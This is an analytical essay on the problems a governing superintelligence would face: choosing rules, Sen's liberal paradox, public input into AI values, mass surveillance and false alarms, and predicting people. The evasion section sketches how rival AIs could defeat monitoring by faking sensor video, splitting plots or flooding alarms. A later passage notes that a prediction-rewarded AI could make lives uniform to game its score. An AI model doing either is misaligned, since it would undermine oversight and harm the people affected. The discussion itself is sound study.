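AI companies have run into these problems with chatbots. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that the company revises as it learns from use. The Spec states that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that readers could interpret this sentence in many ways, and calls the whole document "inherently underspecified".

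A superintelligence might avoid these difficulties by dropping general rules and judging each case on its merits. It could admit the ambulance, stop the car, and let a cyclist through on a quiet morning but not on a crowded afternoon. Each decision might be better than the one a rigid rule would produce. But the cyclist would not know in advance whether she could ride through the park to work. If the AI turned her back, she could not cite a rule to show that it had made a mistake, and she would struggle to tell whether it treated her neighbour more leniently. Voters could not debate or repeal the policy either, because nobody would have written it down.

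The AI could solve part of this by answering questions. The cyclist could ask whether the park was open to her that day and plan her journey around a reliable reply. But she would have to ask again the next day, and she would have no standard by which to criticise the answer. Human courts publish their reasons in doubtful cases, and later judges and the public can examine them. A governing AI could do the same if its makers required it, as long as it kept its decisions few enough for people to follow.

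*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for written principles in today's AI. It discusses Constitutional AI, in which the company Anthropic trains models on an explicit list of principles, many of which draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the thousands of separate judgements that hired workers supply in other training methods.

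### Sen's liberal paradox

Two sensible principles can also contradict each other. An AI's makers might tell it to satisfy people's preferences and to leave private life to the individual. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that no method of ranking outcomes can always do both, even if it protects only one private choice for each of two people.

His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two men called Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

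- (a) Prude reads the book.
- (b) Lewd reads the book.
- (c) Nobody reads it.

As Econlib explains, Prude would most like nobody to read the book (c), but he would rather read it himself (a) than let Lewd read it (b). Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it (a), and would rather read it himself (b) than have nobody read it (c).

The word "Paretian" in Sen's title refers to a principle named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Sen's liberal principle gives each person the final say over some purely personal matter, here whether he himself reads the book. Together, these principles rank the three outcomes as follows:

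1. Both men prefer a to b, so unanimity puts a above b.
2. The only difference between b and c is whether Lewd reads the book. That is his private choice, and he wants to read it, so b is above c.
3. The only difference between c and a is whether Prude reads the book. That is his private choice, and he does not want to, so c is above a.

The ranking is therefore a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. An AI that followed both instructions would have no best option, because whatever it chose, at least one instruction would rank another outcome higher. If it kept switching to a higher-ranked outcome, it would move the book from the shelf to Lewd, then to Prude, then back to the shelf, forever. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the instructions themselves conflict.

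The paradox arises from preferences about other people's private lives. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would object. A narrow mandate mostly avoids the paradox because it covers acts such as releasing an engineered virus, which are not private choices. Under a broad mandate the paradox would arise constantly, since people have strong opinions about how their neighbours dress, worship and bring up their children.

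Economists have argued over the paradox ever since. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a history of the subject, follows the main debates from the 1970s into the 1990s. The simplest solution is to put private choices first and ignore unanimous preferences that conflict with them. Robert Nozick took this approach in 1974, treating rights as limits on what society may decide. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not, which is outcome b, even though both men prefer a. An AI that respected private life in this way would have to leave people with an outcome they all liked less than an available alternative. Many liberals would accept that result, but the AI's makers would have to state explicitly that it is acceptable, because a machine designed to satisfy preferences would otherwise correct it as an error.

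Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Prude can see that if he refuses the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. He might therefore agree to read it himself if Lewd leaves it alone, which gives outcome a. This respects both men's wishes, but somebody has to check that Prude really reads the book and that Lewd does not read it in secret. A governing AI could do this only by watching them at home. It might also skip asking Prude because it predicts that he would waive his right, in which case he would lose the right without having given it up.

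Another option is to measure how strongly people feel. Ng's *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) argues that the problem can be solved if society takes account of the intensity of preferences as well as their order. This requires comparing one person's feelings with another's. OpenAI, for example, asked people to score possible rules for a chatbot from 0 to 10 by how much they cared, but one person's 8 may express the same strength of feeling as another's 5. A superintelligence that understood brains well might make better comparisons. Even so, Lewd's right to read would hardly be a right, because it would last only until enough people minded strongly enough.

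According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can conflict with unanimity even when a theory accounts for the different ways people see the same events. The makers of a governing AI would therefore have to decide which principle takes priority.

### Experts or the public

Either experts or the people who would live under the rules could choose them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches, starting from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and about whether moral questions have correct answers. If experts could prove that their rules were right, the proof might justify imposing them, but nobody can. Supporters of public choice therefore hope to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say.

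One argument for letting the public choose the rules is that it may choose better ones. People often know what is good for them, and experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to. Condorcet's jury theorem provides a mathematical argument. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Real voters also influence each other, so their votes aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also support using a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is in doubt.

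The other main argument for public choice concerns coercion. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its makers' values. To win this argument, supporters of public choice must show that such an AI can coerce its users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem another way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at each step. For example, the assistant doesn't coerce anyone who can easily buy meat without it or switch to an AI with different values. They therefore suggest preventing any one AI from becoming the standard.

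This remedy works for shopping but not for a governing AI, because a person who dislikes a law cannot escape it by choosing another assistant. The makers of a governing AI therefore owe the public a much better justification than a chatbot company does. A democratic process might not provide one, because it needs rules of its own, such as equal votes, which some people may also reject. People with very different values may also agree on so little that the resulting rules cover hardly anything. That would be a serious problem for a broad mandate but less of one for a narrow mandate, such as preventing mass death, which nearly everyone wants.

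Experts might justify their choices with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an AI gives 70% weight to a theory on which a ban on cruel insults does 1 unit of good, and 30% to a theory on which the ban does 5 units of harm. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the AI should not impose the ban, even though the theory that supports it is more likely to be true. The method gives minority views some protection, but someone must still choose the weights. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest that at least some uses of AI need both.

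### A trial of public input

Steingrüber and Baum point out that training methods such as Constitutional AI only put values into a system, and that either experts or the public could supply those values. Anthropic tried asking the public in 2023, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as or better than the one trained on the company's own.

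In August 2025, OpenAI published a trial involving about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, so that OpenAI could compare its rules with participants' preferences.

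On average, participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

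The 80% figure is encouraging but limited evidence that a company's rules can match public opinion. Everyone in the sample could read English, OpenAI chose the prompts, and an AI trained on human preferences interpreted the Spec. Participants ranked the responses to each prompt without weighing trade-offs between the Spec's principles. They advised OpenAI, which made the decisions and did not ask them whether they supported the final amendments. OpenAI acknowledges that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy. Participants were also judging how a chatbot should talk to them, and might have answered differently about a machine that could stop them from acting. Their disagreements over speech are discouraging for a broad mandate, which would have to regulate speech.

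A thousand people is also a tiny share of humanity, and few people have time to debate every rule. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate for that person when they cannot take part. This could make public input much larger and more frequent, but it brings back the problem of machines predicting what people would say. However, the people these agents represent are alive, unlike the imaginary citizens of an extrapolated future, and could object to what the agents said in their name.

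## Detecting forbidden acts

A governing AI would have to notice when somebody was breaking a rule. For preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out, it would also have to notice in time. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says the difficulty depends on how long the act takes to prepare, how much of the preparation an observer could see, and whether it looks any different from things people may do freely. Growing a dangerous virus is therefore easier to catch in time than an insult, because it takes weeks and needs equipment, while an insult takes a second and the same words may be a joke.

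### What the AI would have to watch

An AI with a narrow mandate might be able to watch materials and equipment without monitoring most people. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, as a service, so that nobody would need their own machine. The AI could then check orders for sequences from dangerous viruses, learning a good deal about biologists but almost nothing about anyone else.

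Monitoring suppliers works only while the dangerous act requires something rare. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most homes contain all three, so the AI would have to watch what everyone did. Even an AI allowed to stop only a narrow set of acts might have to observe everything to find them.

A mandate to enforce criminal law would require the AI to watch people from the start, because most crimes need no special equipment. The AI would have to see inside homes to detect domestic violence, and follow payments and conversations to detect fraud. It would also need to know who owns what and who has given permission, since a man climbing through a window may be a burglar or a resident who has lost his keys. A broad mandate would require still more information. For example, to detect favouritism in hiring,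 the AI would have to know who the employer's friends are, who else applied, and why he chose as he did.

The AI also needs a way to turn what it sees into a decision. One simple method is to estimate the probability *p* that a person is committing or preparing an offence, and to intervene when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Here *H* is the harm that stopping a guilty person would prevent, and *C* is the harm of acting against an innocent one. If the offence would kill a million people and the intervention is a ten-minute inspection, a very small *p* is enough. Imprisoning the person for ten years would require a much larger *p*. Better cameras can improve the estimate of *p*, but someone has to set *H* and *C* by moral judgement.

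### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one complete system of this kind, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. He offers it as a picture of very intensive surveillance, not as a finished plan, and gives its parts Orwellian names on purpose. It works like this:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.
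2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
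5. If the wearer still refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest or impose some other penalty.

To protect privacy, the software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people watch for abuse by the officers. In an endnote, Bostrom adds an optional check in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation.

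These protections control who sees a recording and when. The system still collects everything and can restore the names, so the protections guard people against a nosy officer much better than against whoever runs the system.

The gradual response suits slow crimes. Officers have time to talk to someone who spends a week assembling a bomb, but not to someone who suddenly pushes a stranger off a railway platform. A governing AI could replace the officers and react in a fraction of a second, but no one else would have looked at the evidence before it acted.

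Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether better-designed surveillance could detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provable" means very strong guarantees, not necessarily mathematical proof. He is hopeful because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives, so designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. But he does not yet have a design, and ordinary people would need some way to check the guarantees for themselves.

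### The cost

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about US$140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. When the paper appeared in 2019, this was true only if GDP was measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. On that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion, and the system would have cost about 0.8% of it. At market exchange rates, world GDP was a little under $90 trillion, and the share would have been about 1.2%.

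Growth and inflation have since made the claim true on both measures. World GDP is now roughly $120 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at purchasing-power parity, so the shares are about 0.9% and 0.5%. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and chips because countries buy them at world prices.

The $140 is an assumption. It comes to 38 cents a day for the tag, data transmission, constant video analysis and officers' wages. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on using the system to enforce ordinary criminal law, so a government that built it only to stop plagues would have a financial reason to use it against ordinary crime too.

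### False alarms

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 plotters. Suppose a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Although it classifies about 99.9% of people correctly, it flags about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter.

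Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Keeping to that ratio would require an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example, and would still put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

These figures assume that the detector checks each person once, but a worn sensor checks its wearer all day. If an innocent person had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. In practice, the same people would probably set off false alarms repeatedly, such as farmers who store a lot of fertiliser.

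A second check helps greatly if it relies on different evidence. If it also has an error rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it wrongly flags only 8,000 of the 8 million innocent people, or one for each plotter. A third such check leaves about eight worldwide. An inspector can provide independent evidence by visiting a suspected laboratory and finding someone making jam. Asking a hundred citizens to watch the clip that confused the software is not an independent check, because whatever made the scene look suspicious may mislead them too.

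However, requiring extra checks also lets more guilty people through. If each check independently recognises 90% of plotters and the AI acts only when two checks agree, it stops 81% of them and misses the other 19%, or 1,520 people. Catching 81% of burglars would be an excellent result for a police force, but 1,520 people who can each destroy a city are enough to end a civilization.

How much false alarms matter also depends on the response to them. If an officer needed five minutes to review each one, 8 million alarms a day would keep about 83,000 officers busy on eight-hour shifts, a manageable number for the whole world. Arresting 8 million people a day would be impossible as well as unjust.

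### Intent and context

Repeated checks do not help when the offence depends on what a person meant, or on facts that the recording leaves out. Suppose a woman leaves a restaurant in another customer's coat. Whether this is theft depends on whether she knew the coat wasn't hers. The AI could review perfect footage many times and remain just as unsure, because every review would use the same ambiguous evidence. Multiplying the error rates, as in the jam example, works only when the errors are independent.

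To settle the question, the AI would have to find out whether the woman owns a similar coat and what she said to her husband in the taxi. Judging intent more accurately therefore tends to require knowing more about people's private lives. Even a complete record might not be enough, since people are sometimes unsure of their own motives. The difficulty is greatest under a broad mandate, because whether a remark is cruel or a favour is corrupt depends almost entirely on intent and context.

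A narrow mandate can avoid this problem. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may grow the same virus, but the law can require a licence to handle it and make unlicensed handling the offence. The AI then only has to check for a licence. This is reasonable for viruses, because few people have an innocent reason to keep them, but people would not want to apply for a licence for everyday acts such as wearing a coat.

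### Police facial recognition

The police already use live facial recognition, a kind of automatic detection, on millions of people. A camera films a street, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the images and decides whether to stop the person.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The scans led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every operation from 6 January to 16 October 2026, and the entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880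 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,500 arrests. Officers never confirmed a few dozen other matches, so the number of errors may be somewhat higher.

The 17 errors are 0.6% of alerts but only 0.0004% of faces, and people use "false alert rate" for both figures. The second figure is far below the 0.1% error rate assumed in the plotter calculation, but matching a face to a photograph of a known person is much easier than picking out an unknown plotter. The London police also had many people to find, with about one alert for every 1,600 faces. If only one face in a million had belonged to a wanted person, the same error rate would have produced about five correct alerts and 17 false ones.

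Two British trials of similar size show how much this matters. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras during 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported 173 arrests and one false alert. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That trial cost more than £320,000 and also produced one false alert, but no correct ones. The watchlists may have differed, which would also affect the number of genuine matches.

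Small error rates also add up when the system covers everyone. If each of 8 billion people passed one camera a day, the 2026 London rate would produce about 29,000 false alerts a day, or nearly 11 million a year. A longer watchlist would probably produce more, because each face would be more likely to resemble someone on it.

These cameras recognise people, not acts. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham identified a registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. The cameras could not detect that he was breaking the order, which officers discovered when they found he was using a private browsing app.

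The final check by an officer can fail too. South West Londoner reports that officers held a wrongly matched man, Thompson, for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents. Human review adds little if the reviewer trusts the machine more than the evidence in front of him. Thompson brought a legal challenge, but the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court concluded the force's policy complies with human rights law.

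Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the 2024–25 false alerts were Black, and that the force said this imbalance was not statistically significant. That is surprising, because even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, about three times their share of London's population, an unbiased system would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The force may have made a different comparison, and ten cases is a very small sample. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the British government plans a law that would require independent bias tests and create a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

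### Facial recognition and protest in China

The London figures measure the accuracy of matches, not the effect on people's behaviour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares records of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog, it uses 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It finds that unrest in an area led the government to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News reports that the deployments also strengthened China's capacity for AI innovation, and so helped to improve the technology used to suppress protest.

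The study measures purchases and protests, not how many protesters the cameras identified. Arrests may have kept people off the streets, or the fear of being recognised may have been enough. Either way, the government did not need a machine that could read intentions, because it could treat presence in a crowd as the offence, which a camera can easily detect. A governing AI that was bad at judging motives might have similar success if its makers were willing to forbid harmless but visible behaviour.

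### Evasion

Plotters would try to hide from the detector, which the false-alarm calculation doesn't account for. They could encrypt their messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. Bostrom notes that several US government agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. His freedom tag would get around most encryption by filming the screen and recording the speaker before the message was encrypted.

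But a tag cannot film a plot that consists of programs exchanging encrypted data. A governing AI could ban every computer it could not inspect, or treat concealment alone as grounds for suspicion. A ban on encryption would also expose bank payments, medical records and the video from the tags. Most people who hide something are not planning a massacre, so treating secrecy as evidence would add many false alarms.

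Private spaces pose a simpler problem, because a plotter can work in a bedroom if the AI stays out of bedrooms. The Panopticon solves this by putting sensors in most buildings, which leaves almost nowhere private. Tags would still break, run out of power or get covered by a scarf. If one in a thousand failed in one of these ways on a given day, the AI would have 8 million gaps in coverage to explain, and a plotter's gap would look like all the others. Under a narrow mandate, the AI could sometimes let a gap pass and catch the plotter later, when he bought materials. That wouldn't work for a man who beats his wife during the gap, because he needs no materials.

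People could also move to a country without surveillance. Bostrom argues that if a single malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not tolerate even one state that failed to monitor its citizens, even if that state's constitution guaranteed privacy. Detection would then depend on world government as well as technology. A mandate to enforce criminal law would not require worldwide surveillance, because a burglar who emigrates can no longer break into homes in the country he left.

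The most capable evaders might be other AIs. A rival system could divide a plot among many people so that no single person did anything suspicious, feed fake video into the tags, or trigger millions of false alarms on the day of an attack. The detector's past error rate would then be a poor guide to its performance, because the rival would look for cases the detector gets wrong. Nielsen observes that surveillance is much more naturally a monopoly than computation is, which gives the governing AI some advantage. A rival might get powerful computers, but it would struggle to build a second worldwide network of sensors without anyone noticing. To keep that advantage, the governing AI would have to inspect computers as well as people. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town, but a dangerous AI that could run on a laptop would be as hard to find as the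 glass and batteries in Bostrom's hypothetical bomb.

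## Predicting people and societies

A shove on a railway platform involves no preparation that a camera could record, so an AI would have to predict it to prevent it. The AI would also have to predict the effects of its own rules, because some could be unintended.

Predicting one person is much harder than predicting an average. Suppose each of a million people independently has a 2% chance of assaulting someone this year. The AI can be more than 95% sure that the number of attackers will fall within 300 of 20,000, but it can't predict who they will be. Predicting a society's response to a new rule is a different problem, because the rule may change the 2%. Closing bars at ten might reduce assaults, or it might increase them by moving the drinking into people's homes.

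### Predicting one person's life

The best-known test of individual prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams worked with data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine through interviews with parents, teachers and children, and through tests in the home. For half the families, the teams could also see six outcomes at age 15, and they had to predict them for the rest. The six were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main carer had lost a job, or the carer had taken part in job training.

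The organisers scored the predictions with a version of *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all of them were wrong about the same unusual families, such as those that were evicted. This is a problem for preventive policing, which is mostly a search for unusual people.

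In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, instead of six, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Height, weight and household income were among the most predictable. Measures that combined many answers were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median *R*² of 0.06 against 0.02. A teenager's general behaviour is therefore easier to predict than a particular act, which is what preventive policing has to predict. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and leave open whether newer ones would do better.

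One newer method is to give a language model a person's past answers and have it answer new questions as that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that a set of these "digital twins" predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the accuracy people achieved in repeating their own answers. But a model can score well by knowing what most people say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality questionnaires and found that models often stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only a partial one. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared written answers and found that a person's wording was only slightly more similar to their own twin's than to that of a randomly chosen twin. Similarly, a model that always predicts no attacks on a quiet street will almost always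 be right, but it will miss any attack that does happen.

### Method, data and chance

A prediction can fail because the method is poor, because the data leave out important information, or because the outcome depends on chance. A superintelligence could presumably improve the method and might be able to collect the missing data, but it could not remove chance. Lundberg, one of the Challenge's organisers, gave Nautilus the example of a parent's death, which no computational method could foresee from a fact such as family income. But what looks like chance depends on what the observer knows. A fatal car crash that seems like pure bad luck to someone with only a survey may be less surprising to someone who saw the driver drinking. For this reason, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the Challenge does not show that lives are inherently unpredictable, though it does suggest that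 predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

A contest in the Netherlands came closer to separating the three causes. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They had official records on about 6 million people and a survey with known outcomes for 1,382. The best model based on the records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one. The best model based on the survey identified 66%, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child.

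A language model and other advanced systems did no better than established techniques, and combining the best models did not help. Once a model had learned from the records of about 100,000 people, adding more people helped very little. Some facts mattered much more than others. The survey's models became much worse without people's answers about whether they intended to have a child, and the official records had nothing equivalent.

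To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which people's intentions were fully known and only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were random. They used a score called F1, which combines the two percentages above and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. An ideal model of the survey group would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94, while the best real model scored 0.76. Chance in reproduction explains part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from imperfect data and methods or from other kinds of chance. Nobody has calculated a similar upper limit for predicting violence or fraud.

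Entrants in these contests predicted events years ahead, often from old information. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, points out that a long delay leaves time for many chance events that the data do not include. A governing AI with live sensors would have a much easier task if it only had to predict the next few seconds, when it could see a raised arm or hear a quarrel getting worse. The contest results are therefore strong evidence against labelling a nine-year-old a future criminal, but weak evidence against predicting a punch just before somebody throws it.

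### Predicting averages

Current AI is much better at predicting averages. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. To stop the models from remembering the answers, she used results that came out after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For men's height, that would be about 4 millimetres. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly accurately. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

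Two of the studies examined real rules, a ban on phones in schools and a restriction on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. An AI with this ability could compare several versions of a rule before imposing any of them. But Vivalt could include only studies with detailed plans and results that matched them, and these may be unusually easy to predict. Nearly all were also randomised experiments, which usually change conditions for some people while the rest of society stays the same. Paying a few hundred people to report noisy neighbours, for example, might make their streets quieter, but paying everyone to do it might make neighbours distrust each other.

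More data on human behaviour would probably improve such predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than the same model's did before this training. But *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of this research, reports blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. An AI with a broad mandate would deal with those subjects every day, although they hardly matter for a narrow task such as stopping a plague.

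### Predicting events and the effects of rules

AI has also become good at predicting public events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. One man in Texas had built the winning system in less than 150 hours. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters clearly beat the bots as recently as the second quarter of 2025, and in February 2026 Metaculus still projected that AI would not overtake its professionals until mid-2027.

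The best human forecasters may not have entered the Cup, and its questions covered only four months, so its results do not show that AI has overtaken them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The best AI systems seem to be about as good as very good human forecasters over a few months, but nobody has tested them properly over years.

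Unlike an oil trader, who needs to know what will happen, a lawmaker needs to know what would happen if a rule were in force. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional prediction can mislead. An AI might correctly predict that towns with a curfew will have more violence than towns without one, but the curfew may not be the cause, because violent towns are more likely to impose one.

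An AI could try to separate cause from coincidence by comparing many combinations of circumstances, but Astral Codex Ten found no studies of how well this works. The institute's researchers are testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can reload a society, but a governing AI could impose a curfew in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others. It could test far more rules this way than any human government has.

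Prediction would work best while society stayed fairly stable, because forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because that method works badly in a field that changes so fast. After a singularity, much of social life might change just as fast. For example, an AI would have no past records of how people quarrel over an inheritance when the dead parent has left a working copy of her mind.

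### Predictions that change what they predict

When an AI publishes a prediction, people can react to it and make it wrong. In separate papers published in 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a public prediction could still be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani considered social events in general, including prices. Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead voters to join the winning side or help the losing one. Both papers showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a prediction that will still be correct after people react to it, and the forecaster has to find it.

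Suppose an AI announces what share of a city's students will attend a protest. The higher the number, the more students decide that the protest can manage without them. If *F* is the announced forecast and *T* is the actual turnout, their reaction might be:

*T* = 0.8 − 0.5*F*

If the AI announces 80%, only 40% come. A correct forecast *F* has to equal the turnout it produces, so *F* = 0.8 − 0.5*F*, which gives *F* ≈ 0.53. If the AI announces 53%, about 53% of the students come.

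The AI could also find this number by trial and error. After announcing 80% and seeing 40%, it might announce 40% for the next protest and see 60%, then announce 60% and see 50%. Each error is half the size of the last, because an extra percentage point in the forecast reduces turnout by only half a point. If it reduced turnout by more than a full point, the errors would grow, and this method wouldn't find the correct forecast even though one would still exist.

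The general proof assumes that turnout doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so at some forecast from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal. More than one forecast may meet this condition. If students go only when they expect a crowd, a forecast of either 5% or 90% might come true, and an AI that chose between them would be deciding the size of the protest.

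In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three other computer scientists extended this idea to machine learning under the name "performative prediction". A bank's model, for example, predicts who will repay a loan, but applicants change their behaviour to get a more favourable prediction. The bank can retrain the model on the new behaviour, and if people react mildly enough, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the behaviour it causes. Such a model is stable, but another might have produced behaviour that was easier to predict or better for everyone. This is a danger for government by AI, because an AI rewarded for accurate predictions could improve its score by making people's lives more uniform.

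### People who do the opposite

No announced yes-or-no forecast can be correct about someone who is able and determined to do the opposite. Suppose Dana has decided to prove the AI wrong about whether she will attend the protest. If it announces that she will go, she stays home, and if it announces that she will stay home, she goes. The turnout forecast could be correct because turnout changed smoothly in response to the announced number, but Dana's attendance can't change smoothly because she either goes or doesn't.

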